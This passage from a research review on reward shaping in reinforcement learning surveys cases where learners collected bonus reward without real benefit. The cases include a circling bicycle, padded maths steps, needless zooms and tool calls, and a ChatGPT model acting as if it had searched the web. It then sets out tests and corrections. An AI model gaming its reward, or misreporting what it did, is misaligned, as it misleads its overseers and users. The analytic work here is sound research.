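| Moving towards a goal on a simulated bicycle | Not reported | Harmful: the bicycle circled and did not reach the goal | The bicycle's path | Moderate: the reward explains the circling, but Randløv and Alstrøm describe it only briefly |
| Touching the ball in robot soccer | Not reported | Harmful: the robot stayed beside the ball | The robot's behaviour | Weak: Ng and colleagues mention it in passing |
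| Seeing unpredictable images in a maze | Not reported | Harmful: much slower learning | Burda and colleagues set the trap on purpose | Strong: the same maze without a television is the comparison |
| Reaching unfamiliar screens in Atari games | Not measured | Mixed: a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge, about zero over 60 games | Scores with and without a bonus | Strong: Ali Taïga and colleagues ran each game five times |
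| Writing high-scoring steps in mathematics | More than 140 steps in one response | Harmful: 11.2% accuracy, against 30.6% with answer rewards alone | Lower accuracy and longer responses | Strong: Gao and colleagues prevented the drop by changing the step reward |
| Zooming in on a picture | 100% of rollouts | Close to zero: +0.7 points on one benchmark, −2.2 on another | Accuracy with and without a bonus | Strong for the rate, weak for accuracy: Kim and colleagues trained each model once |
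| Calling Python, with no bonus (control) | 8.6 calls per question on AIME 2025 | Little from most calls: 23.3% accuracy, against 24.2% with 2.5 calls | A cost per call | Moderate: Zeng and colleagues' comparison includes extra training |
| Using creature words in ChatGPT | "Goblin" up 175% from an unknown starting rate | Not measured | Complaints from users, then reports from staff | Fairly strong that a reward favoured the words: OpenAI gives no evidence on benefit |
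| Doing sums in a web browser in ChatGPT | 35 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 | Harmful: the model acted as if it had searched | Real conversations after release | Strong for the rate: Williams and colleagues do not study the cause |

In the cases with a measured outcome, the learner could collect extra reward while the true objective stayed level or fell. The selection rate alone is a poor guide to whether a reward term is at fault, since Zeng and colleagues' models called Python often even without a bonus, and "goblin" became a nuisance while it was probably still rare.

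Harmful options are easier to catch than useless ones. It was obvious that the bicycle never reached its destination, and padding cut accuracy on MATH by nearly two thirds. The zooms and the extra Python calls left accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers found the waste only by training a second model under a different reward. Harmful options are probably overrepresented among known cases, because nobody has a strong motive to investigate a useless habit that wastes little.

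The cases also differ in whether anyone meant to reward the behaviour. Designers explicitly rewarded approaching the goal and zooming, and a careful reader could have found the fault in the formula. Nobody meant to reward steps made of emoji or the word "goblin", but a scoring network overrated the steps and a reward for playful style happened to favour the word. OpenAI has attributed the browser habit to a training bug that accidentally rewarded shallow use of the web tool.

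Some habits spread beyond the setting where the reward applies. The bicycle circled in one task, but creature words also became more common in conversations where OpenAI never applied the Nerdy reward. A test limited to the rewarded setting would miss that spread.

### Why comparing rollouts misleads

Comparing rollouts that used an option with rollouts that did not is an unreliable way to judge the option when the model chooses it more often on some questions than on others.

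Suppose 500 questions are hard and 500 are easy. The model gets 40% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right with or without the tool, so the tool doesn't affect accuracy. The model calls the tool on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with a call | 160 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
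| Correct without a call | 40 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The useless tool appears to lower accuracy by 30 points, but it would appear to raise accuracy by 30 points if the model called it mainly on easy questions. The same comparison can also hide a real benefit. If each call on a hard question raised the chance of success from 40% to 50%, accuracy with a call would be 58%, still 22 points below accuracy without one.

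Average rewards are also a misleading guide to what training will encourage. With a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool, a call raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.44 on a hard question and from 0.90 to 0.99 on an easy one. Group-relative training compares rollouts on the same question, so it will encourage the calls. But across all questions, rollouts with a call earn 0.55 on average and rollouts without one earn 0.80, so a designer reading only those averages might conclude that training will discourage the tool.

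Sorting questions by difficulty removes the false gap in this example because every hard question is equally hard. But real questions vary in difficulty within any category, and the model may make its calls only on the hardest ones.

Comparing rollouts on a single question is better but can still mislead. Suppose half the rollouts begin with a sound plan and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half begin with a muddled plan and succeed 40% of the time. If the model calls the tool after 80% of the muddled plans and 20% of the sound ones, the false 30-point gap returns. To avoid this, the tester rather than the model has to decide which attempts can use the tool.

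### Inspecting the reward before training

The easiest tests to run need no training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to published research on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four reveals a problem with the reward function, while failing any of the others is a warning. The right-hand column shows how each check applies to a tool bonus.

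| Check | What to look for | Example with a tool bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to act, with no guarantee that they are safe | The bonus rewards the call itself, whether or not it helped |
| 2. Preference order | Two attempts that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | A correct answer with a needless call scores above the same answer without one |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A reward that accepts more risk than people would | A bonus of 0.1 makes 54.5% accuracy with the tool worth as much as 60% without it |
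| 4. Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | The model zooms in on every question |
| 5. Missing attribute | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | Computing time and delay |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for delay and for the number of turns that cause it |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers who adjusted the reward until the policy looked good | Raising the bonus until the model calls the tool often |
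| 8. Incomplete description | A missing reward formula, discount factor, time step or rule for ending an attempt | A paper that does not state the size of its bonus |

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and found clear shaping in 13 of them. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. Such habits often accompany good driving but can conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

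They studied ten papers in more detail, and eight used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. In one, the researchers did acknowledge that their car failed to follow the best path partly because the reward kept it near the centre of the track.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. In a hypothetical example, if a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 20 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while staying parked earns none.

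The other two reward functions ranked the crash correctly but failed the check on risk. This check adds a successful trip and finds the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score for parking = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash.

Suppose parking scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −100. Then p is 0.5, so driving scores as well as parking even with one crash for every successful trip. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, that is one crash every 15 kilometres. Raising this to a million kilometres per crash would require a crash score of about −10 million.

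Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards of safety don't apply.

To check for a loophole, the tester takes an attempt that shows the suspect behaviour, removes that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and scores both versions. If the worse version scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. The closed-loop test applies the same idea to a lap of the bicycle. The method also suits a learned scorer, whose formula nobody can usefully read. A tester can delete a trivial step from a solution, or a goblin from a metaphor, and score the text again.

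All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned to one algorithm and one length of training may work badly with others. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping term, provided designers define it separately from the true reward, so that they can change the help the learner gets without changing the goal.

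Inspecting the reward shows which option it favours, but not whether a learner will discover that option or whether the option helps. For example, a bonus for using a tool fails this first check even when the tool is excellent.

### Logging each part of the reward

Once training starts, the next easiest test is to log each reward component separately. In the earlier example, where the total reward rose from 0.612 to 0.66, you would see in separate logs that the task reward stayed at 0.60 while the bonus rose from 0.012 to 0.06, so the bonus accounts for the whole increase.

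Knox and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the return from both the true reward and the shaped reward. Of the eight papers with shaping that they examined in detail, only three reported any return, and most judged their policies by other measures. Readers therefore could not easily tell whether a car crashed because training had failed or because the reward allowed it.

Average rewards can still hide how a small bonus affects training through group-relative advantages. It would be better to log the advantages calculated with and without the bonus. Counting the groups that have nonzero advantages only because of the bonus would have shown whether all-correct groups drove Kim and colleagues' model to zoom in every rollout.

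Separate records also make it possible to trace an unexpected habit. OpenAI's audit identified the Nerdy reward as the source because it examined individual reward signals. A record of total reward alone would not have been enough.

Logs are less informative when the task reward rises along with the bonus, because the option may be helping or the model may be improving for other reasons.

### Blocking or forcing the option

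To tell these explanations apart, a tester can give a trained model the same questions twice, once with the option allowed and once with it blocked. This requires two sets of answers but no further training.

A tester can run a finer version of the test on language models. Their state is the question plus the text so far, as Yang and colleagues explain, so the tester can stop a rollout just before a tool call and continue it several times with the call and several times without it. Everything before the call is identical, so any consistent difference comes from allowing the call. This works well for cropping a fixed picture, but less well for a web search, which may return different pages each time.

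The tester should remove the tool entirely, because Ma and colleagues found that describing it but forbidding its use can itself lower accuracy. Doing so lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the V* benchmark by 25.6 points before training.

Forcing the option instead tests whether the tool could help where the model doesn't call it. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and also failed after training with the tool available. The model had made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82.

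More calls would not necessarily have fixed those answers. The model did call the tool on the other 99 questions. It cropped the wrong region in 52, cropped the right region but still answered wrongly in 37, and in the remaining 10 the target was still too hard to make out. These were all failures, so the figures don't measure how often crops succeed in general, but they do show that a small benefit can reflect poor use of a tool rather than a poor tool. Giving the model crops chosen by a person would help distinguish these two causes.

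Other options must be blocked in other ways. A tester can delete the trivial steps from padded mathematics and let the model answer from what remains. For creature words, the tester can rewrite the metaphor and ask readers which version they prefer.

### Crossing the bonus with the option

The test that takes the most compute is training the model again without the bonus. It is most informative when combined with the blocking test, which gives four results because both the original and retrained models are tested with the option allowed and with it blocked. The table shows invented accuracies for five possible explanations.

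| Explanation | Bonus, allowed | Bonus, blocked | No bonus, allowed | No bonus, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option does nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The model depends on the option but gains nothing overall | 60% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| The bonus taught a useful skill with the option | 66% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Practice with the option taught something that lasts without it | 64% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
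| The extra use does harm | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each comparison answers its own question:

- **Bonus model, allowed against blocked:** how much the option adds for the model that learned with the bonus.
- **No-bonus model, allowed against blocked:** how much the option adds for the model that learned without it.
- **Option allowed, bonus against no bonus:** how much the bonus changed results in normal use.
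- **Option blocked, bonus against no bonus:** what the bonus taught or damaged apart from using the option.

Either test alone can mislead. If the model has come to depend on the option, blocking it suggests the option is worth 8 points, although a model trained without the bonus does just as well. If the model learned something lasting from practicing the option, blocking it makes no difference, and only retraining without the bonus reveals the 4-point gain.

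Interpreting these results requires the selection rate. If the no-bonus model has stopped using the option, as Kim and colleagues' model almost did, its two scores will be nearly equal no matter how useful the option could be. In that case, subtracting the no-bonus gap from the bonus gap measures what the bonus added by keeping the option in use.

Kim and colleagues report both scores with zooming allowed, but they did not test either trained model with zooming blocked. Ma and colleagues come closest to the full test because they did runs with and without a bonus, though they report the results as gains and harms.

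A third training run, without the option, shows whether the model learned anything from having access to it. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL without the tool, it finished 0.8 points ahead of the model trained with the tool and no bonus, with both tested without the tool. Qwen3-VL finished 0.3 points behind in the same comparison. Access to the tool therefore had no clear lasting benefit in these runs, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment with entropy regularization. The two experiments used different tasks, so both results could be right.

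During training, the paired runs differed by an average of 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.9 for Qwen3-VL, even though they ended less than a point apart. The tool may have caused some of the difference during training, but swings of that size are a reason to distrust a 1-point gap between two single runs.

The remedy is to repeat each run, though this takes a lot of compute. If repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliably detecting a 1-point effect of the bonus takes about 16 runs with it and 16 without. With four runs of each, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment, the test would reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more.

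### How many questions a test needs

Even with fixed models, chance affects which questions end up in the test. Researchers commonly plan for 5% significance and 80% power. The test then reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists, and detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

If the two conditions use different questions, each condition needs about

2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

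questions, where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. To detect a 1-point change near 60% accuracy, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0001, or about 37,600 questions per condition.

Using the same questions in both conditions is far more efficient, because questions with the same result in both cancel out. The number needed is then about

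2.8² × share of questions whose result changes / d².

If 10% of answers change, the test needs about 7,800 questions. About 780 answers would then change, perhaps 430 from wrong to right and 350 from right to wrong. The net gain of about 80 is 2.8 times the typical chance variation of 28 (the square root of 780).

| Difference to detect | Different questions, per condition | Same questions, 10% change | Same questions, 20% change |
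|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,600 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 310 | 630 |

Kim and colleagues collected eight answers per model to each of 5,250 questions. These 42,000 answers give less information than answers to 42,000 separate questions would. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, the other seven add nothing. With one answer to each question, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 1.2 points if 10% of results change and 1.7 if 20% do. Averaging eight answers lowers these figures somewhat, but the observed difference was only 0.7 points.

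A preference test for creature words would also need a large sample. It would take about 4,900 comparisons to detect that readers prefer the plainer version 52% of the time rather than the 50% expected if they were indifferent. Each comparison should come from a different reader or conversation, since repeated judgements by one person would have the same problem as repeated answers to one question.

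### Showing that a benefit is negligible

A test that finds no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't show that there is none. A rough calculation that treats Kim and colleagues' scores as single answers to 5,250 separate questions per model gives a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to +2.3 points for the bonus's effect. The bonus may therefore have done slight harm, nothing, or enough good to be worth having. Including the variation between training runs would widen the interval.

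Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the tester can conclude at 5% significance that the difference is negligible. The level is 90% because the method combines two tests at 5%, one for a benefit above the margin and one for a harm below it. The table uses invented results and a margin of 1 point either way.

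| Estimated benefit | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | Negligible |
| 0.2 points | −2.0 to 2.4 | Undecided |
| 0.7 points | 0.2 to 1.2 | Positive, but possibly negligible |
| 3.0 points | 2.0 to 4.0 | Large enough to matter |

The interval has to be for the difference itself. Ma and colleagues give separate 95% intervals for Qwen2.5-VL's final accuracy, 60.6% to 65.9% without the tool and 62.8% to 68.0% with it. Because both scores come from the same questions, the overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the 2-point gap is real. A tester can draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculate the gap on the new set. Doing this 1,000 times gives an interval for the gap that accounts for the shared questions.

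Showing that a difference is negligible takes slightly more data than detecting one of the same size. With a 1-point margin, 80% power and a true difference of zero, the tester needs about 8,600 questions if both conditions use the same questions and 10% of results differ between them. If the conditions use different questions, each needs about 41,100. If the true benefit is half a point, the test with shared questions needs about 24,700, because the benefit is closer to the margin.

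The margin should reflect the resources the option uses, and the tester should fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise the tester can easily choose a margin that gives the preferred conclusion. The selection rate also matters. If the model calls a tool on 10% of questions and the tool adds 5 points on those, overall accuracy rises by only half a point. With a 1-point margin, a large enough test would probably classify the tool's benefit as negligible, even though one call in twenty corrects an answer. For a rarely used option, the tester should therefore measure the benefit per call.

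## How to correct a useless term

When tests show that a rewarded option has no benefit, the designer has to change the reward. Potential-based shaping stops profitable loops, and capping or subtracting step scores stops padding, but these repairs only work for terms of a particular form. The corrections in the table work for almost any shaping term, including a tool bonus. They differ in what the designer has to know to use them.

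| Correction | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Delete the term and retrain | Which term causes the habit, and that the learner can manage without it |
| Withdraw the term during training | That the term helps at first, and roughly when it stops helping |
| Pay or charge by need | How much the option helps on each question |
| Let training set the weight | That the task reward measures the true objective well |

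### Deleting the term

The simplest correction is to delete the term. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training without the tool bonus nearly eliminated zooming and lowered accuracy on the main test by less than a point. But deleting a term can also remove help that the learner needs. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent never found the goal without its exploration bonus.

Retraining should start from a copy of the model saved before the bonus took effect. If the designer deletes the bonus but continues training the current model, the habit it rewarded may remain. When an option neither helps nor hurts, rollouts with and without it receive the same average reward, so training does not systematically discourage it. A habit that lowers the task reward is more likely to fade, which may be why Su and colleagues' model stopped using its image tools.

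Even a harmful habit can persist if the model almost never does anything else. In group-relative training, if a model zooms in 99% of rollouts, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a rollout without a zoom. At 99.9%, the figure is 0.8%. In all other groups, every rollout zooms, so training cannot compare zooming with answering directly. Blocking the tool in some training rollouts would supply that comparison.

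A small penalty per call can reduce a habit without restarting training, as it did for the Python calls in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Any examples of the habit remain in the training data after the term is deleted from the reward, so OpenAI also filtered out examples containing creature words.

### Withdrawing a bonus during training

If a bonus helps only at the start, the designer can reduce it to zero while training continues. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes this approach for a model that can divide work among copies of itself. A main agent, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents, gives each a part of the task, and runs them in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator.

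Without encouragement, the orchestrator can settle into doing all the work itself, much as the image models stopped zooming. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. To prevent it, the reward includes two shaping terms:

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel bonus + λ₂ × finish bonus.

The parallel bonus rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. By itself, it could lead the orchestrator to create many sub-agents without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which the report calls spurious parallelism. If the bonus were 0.01 per sub-agent, creating 50 sub-agents with nothing useful to do would earn 0.5, half as much as a correct answer worth 1.

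The finish bonus rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their assignments. If only 10 of 50 sub-agents finish, the finish rate is 20%. The bonus discourages impossible or badly defined assignments, but not trivial ones, because 50 sub-agents that each look up today's date would all finish.

The Kimi Team also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest sub-agent's steps).

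Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to create three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 8 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The total is 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 critical steps, compared with 32 if the same work is done in sequence. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a pointless two-step task leaves the total at 14. The limit therefore encourages useful division of work but doesn't penalize waste that finishes before the slowest sub-agent.

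Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so the task result alone determines the reward at the end. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work early and gradually shifting the focus to task success. The orchestrator then earns no reward for extra sub-agents. As with deleting the terms, though, it may keep creating them if they don't lower its reward.

Whether a bonus can be phased out gradually also depends on the training algorithm. *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus's influence shrinks as the bonus does. Ordinary group-relative training includes that division, so in all-correct groups the bonus would keep its full effect until it was almost exactly zero. A designer who copied the schedule into such training would remove the bonus from those groups suddenly.

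The finished system does benefit from its sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* reports 78.4% accuracy with sub-agents on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and 60.6% for the same model working alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it scored 79.0% with sub-agents and 72.7% without, and sub-agents let the system reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the gain on BrowseComp probably comes from keeping each agent's text short. The single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard its history, which reduces the lead from 17.8 points to 3.5.

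These comparisons measure the value of sub-agents, not of the bonuses or their withdrawal. An ablation would require training one orchestrator without the bonuses and another with constant bonuses. The main text of the technical report includes neither run, and it doesn't give the bonuses' starting weights or schedule. It reports that parallel work increased gradually during training, but without the schedule we can't tell whether the increase continued after the bonuses ended.

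*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise concludes that the public material lacks the ablation detail and other information needed to reproduce the method. The paper describes the parallel bonus as a reward for genuine speed-up, whereas the technical report describes a reward for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because a reward for speed-up would give nothing for idle sub-agents.

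One later result is consistent with a habit persisting after its bonus was removed. *SwarmBench* (2026) prompted several models to act as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents they ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways and the test did not vary their training.

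### Charging for unnecessary searches

When an option helps on some questions and not on others, deleting its bonus may not be enough to stop the useless calls, and penalising every call can stop the useful ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a question needs four searches, which raise accuracy from 10% to 45%. If each search carries a penalty of 0.1 whether or not the answer is right, the average reward is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 for searching and 0.10 for guessing, so training favours guessing. With a penalty of 0.01, searching would average 0.41 and remain worthwhile. A flat penalty therefore has to be small enough to keep useful calls worthwhile on the questions that need the most of them.

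Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, adjust the charge to each question. During training, their method records n, the fewest searches in any correct answer to that question so far. If a later correct answer uses m searches, its reward is

0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × max(0, m − n)).

F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference answer, and an answer counts as correct when F1 is at least 0.8. Below that, the second part of the reward is zero, so extra searches don't lower the reward for a wrong answer. A badly formatted response scores −1.

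| Searches beyond the recorded minimum | Reward for a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.55 |

Lan and colleagues say the penalty applies only to questions the model can answer from its own knowledge, but their formula also penalizes extra searches on questions it can't. For example, if the shortest correct answer on record took two searches, a third search lowers the reward.

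In the four-search example, n stays at 4 as long as no rollout finds a shorter route, so the necessary searches incur no penalty. But a single correct guess made without searching sets n to 0. Lan and colleagues sampled 12 rollouts per question in each of 10 passes through the data, or 120 attempts per question. If 12 of those skip the search and each has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, there is a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. From then on, the formula treats the question as needing no search.

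This can suppress useful searches. With n at 0, a correct answer after one search earns 0.74 and a correct guess earns 1. If the model guesses correctly 60% of the time and wrong answers earn nothing, a search has to raise accuracy above about 81% to increase the expected reward. A search that raised accuracy to 75% would lower it.

As well as using the penalty, LightSearcher adds advice and one successful example to the prompt during training. A language model writes the advice by comparing good and bad rollouts. Lan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. In the table, "judged score" is a quality rating by another language model.

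| Training | F1 | Judged score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no advice | 51.3 | 63.1 | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 49.3 | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 65.3 | 2.06 |
| All parts | 54.1 | 64.2 | 1.62 |

The penalty alone cut searches by more than half, but the judged score fell by 5 points, so some of the searches it removed were probably useful. With the advice, the penalty cut searches by 21% and the judged score by only 1.1 points. Across four benchmarks, the full method made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier method with similar accuracy, and took 48.6% less time. Lan and colleagues also tested OTC, a method with a simpler penalty, which made fewer searches than LightSearcher but was less accurate.

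### Scaling the reward by measured benefit

Instead of inferring need from the shortest correct answer, a designer can measure the tool's benefit before training. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, did this for a model that can crop images, select parts of videos and draw paths. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, answered each training question eight times with tools and eight times without. The difference in accuracy is the question's benefit score, ΔS. Each rollout then receives the usual reward plus

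0.6 × ΔS × exp(−2 × ((k − K)/K)²),

where k is the number of tool calls and K is the maximum allowed. The table applies this to two questions, with a limit of four calls.

| Tool calls | Tools raise accuracy by 50 points | Tools lower accuracy by 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The reward has the right sign in both columns, whereas a flat bonus would also reward harmful calls. But on a question where tools help, the reward keeps rising with every call up to the limit. If one crop is enough to read a sign in the image, three more crops add 0.20 to the reward without improving the answer. The formula also adds this amount when the final answer is wrong. Need-based rewards can therefore still encourage useless calls on questions where the first call was useful.

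Benefit scores from eight attempts are also noisy. If a tool has no effect on a question that the larger model gets right half the time, chance alone gives ΔS a standard deviation of 0.25. The errors should mostly cancel over many questions, but each one can still train the model wrongly on that question.

Group-relative training can make this worse. In all-correct groups, the size of ΔS cancels out, as the size of a tool bonus does, so only its sign matters. A ΔS of +0.125, which can come from one extra correct answer in eight, then has the same effect as a ΔS of +1.

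Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary group-relative training after the same worked examples. Their method raised the average over four image and video benchmarks from 67.6% to 69.9%, with the largest gain on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video (42.3% to 46.7%). The average stayed between 68.5% and 69.9% when they varied the weight, normally 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

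They also trained a model without tools, which averaged 65.5%, 4.4 points below the full method, and they attribute the gap to tool use. This probably overstates the tools' effect, since the full method also includes training on worked examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning with tools but without those examples averaged 65.9%, only 0.4 points above the model without tools.

Wang and colleagues give indirect evidence that their model made fewer unnecessary tool calls. Its responses became much shorter early in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the model dropping needless calls. The benefit score may not have caused the decline in calls, because Kim and colleagues' model also stopped zooming under the task reward alone.

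Another weakness is that the benefit scores come from a larger model and never change. A 7-billion-parameter model may need a crop where the larger model doesn't, and it may stop needing one as it learns. *AdaVDR* (2026), which describes an agent that researches questions about videos, bases its rewards on each tool call's contribution and necessity. It also chooses worked examples according to what the model in training can already do.

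### Learning the weight from the task reward

A designer who doesn't know whether a term helps can let training find out. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping term by a weight that can differ between states and actions:

total reward = task reward + z(s, a) × shaping term.

Training then alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The outer loop tests the resulting policy on the task reward alone and adjusts the weights to increase that reward. A weight rises if the behaviour it encourages increases the task reward, and falls if that behaviour reduces it.

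A simple case shows how the outer loop can connect a weight to the task reward. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and calls a tool with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A call changes the average task reward by d and earns a bonus of 1, weighted by z.

1. The inner loop takes a step of size η, which changes θ by η × p(1 − p) × (d + z).
2. If z had been slightly higher, θ would have risen by an extra η × p(1 − p) for each unit of z.
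3. The task reward changes with θ at a rate of p(1 − p) × d.

Multiplying the last two results gives the effect of the weight on the task reward. For a small step, this is about

η × [p(1 − p)]² × d.

The weight therefore moves in the direction of d. It rises if the tool helps and falls if the tool does harm, and it can become negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty. If the tool is useless and free, d is zero and the weight stays at its initial value, so the policy continues to collect the bonus, as it would under Chen and colleagues' constraint. To correct a useless call, the designer has to subtract its cost from the task reward. A cost of 0.01 makes d −0.01, so the weight begins to fall.

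The formula is also a reason to start the outer loop early. When the policy calls the tool half the time, [p(1 − p)]² is 0.0625. When it calls the tool 99% of the time, the value is about 0.0001, so the weight changes more than 600 times more slowly.

### Tests with good and bad advice

Hu and colleagues first tested the method on cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with attempts of up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping term added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. With a fixed set of pushes, ordinary training reached about 170 steps, and adding the helpful term brought every shaping method close to 200. When pushes could be of any strength, two variants of the learned-weight method raised the average weight from 1.0, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

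They then reversed the term, so that it subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Simply adding this term kept performance low throughout training. But the term still carried useful information because it was wrong in a consistent way. With learned weights, the average weight became negative and most of the damage disappeared. In the version with pushes of any strength, the best two variants reached about 180 steps, close to ordinary training without a shaping term, while a third reached 130. In the other version, the best two did better than ordinary training.

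A random term carries no such information. When Hu and colleagues gave the learner random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, all three variants reached 150 steps in the version with fixed pushes. The other shaping methods did worse, but ordinary training without any shaping term reached 170 steps. Deleting an uninformative term may therefore work better than learning to ignore it.

The MuJoCo tests used five simulated robots, each with a task reward and a shaping term that rewarded using little force in the joints, which often conflicts with moving well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, two of the variants scored far higher than the methods that used the term as given. The robot's average force fell and then rose again, which suggests that the shaping term guided training until the outer loop reversed it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the term made the problems harder, so their scores may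 fall short of the best results on these robots.

A single weight on the shaping term can be enough. In cartpole, when the term was always helpful or always harmful, using one weight for all states led to better and faster learning than using weights that varied by state. Varying weights did better when the term was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A tool bonus that helps on detailed pictures and does harm on simple ones resembles the case where varying weights did better.

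Gupta and colleagues give the outer loop more freedom. The reward in their method can take the form

learned function + φ₂ × task reward + φ₃ × shaping term,

where training adjusts the function and both weights. The learned function can correct the shaping term in particular places. In their grid example, it could subtract 50 points in the central square, which would cancel the bonus there without changing any other reward. This flexibility may help explain why the method did well with both good and bad advice on CartPole and MountainCar.

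### Cost and the need for a sound task reward

The outer loop needs extra computing because it has to estimate how a change in the weights would have changed the policy. Hu and colleagues propose three ways to do this:

- **Explicit mapping** gives the weights to the policy as an input. Its cost grows only with the number of parameters in the weight function.
- **Meta-gradient learning** traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update. Its cost grows with the number of samples multiplied by the combined number of parameters in the policy and the weight function.
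- **Incremental meta-gradient learning** also traces their effect through earlier updates. It stores a number for every pair of policy parameter and weight parameter.

The incremental method would be hard to use on a language model. With 7 billion policy parameters and a single weight, it would store 7 billion extra numbers. A weight function with 1,000 parameters would require 7 trillion. A designer with a single bonus could instead train separate models with weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and compare their accuracy. This takes three full training runs, but the run with a weight of 0 also shows the effect of deleting the bonus.

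Changing the reward during training can also make learning unstable. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, warn that a shaping reward can mislead the policy while the reward is still being learned. In their rival method, a second learner builds the shaping reward from scratch and is penalized each time it switches the reward on. They also object that Hu and colleagues' method requires a useful shaping term to begin with. The reversed cartpole term suggests that this objection is too strong, although the random term supports a weaker version of it. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

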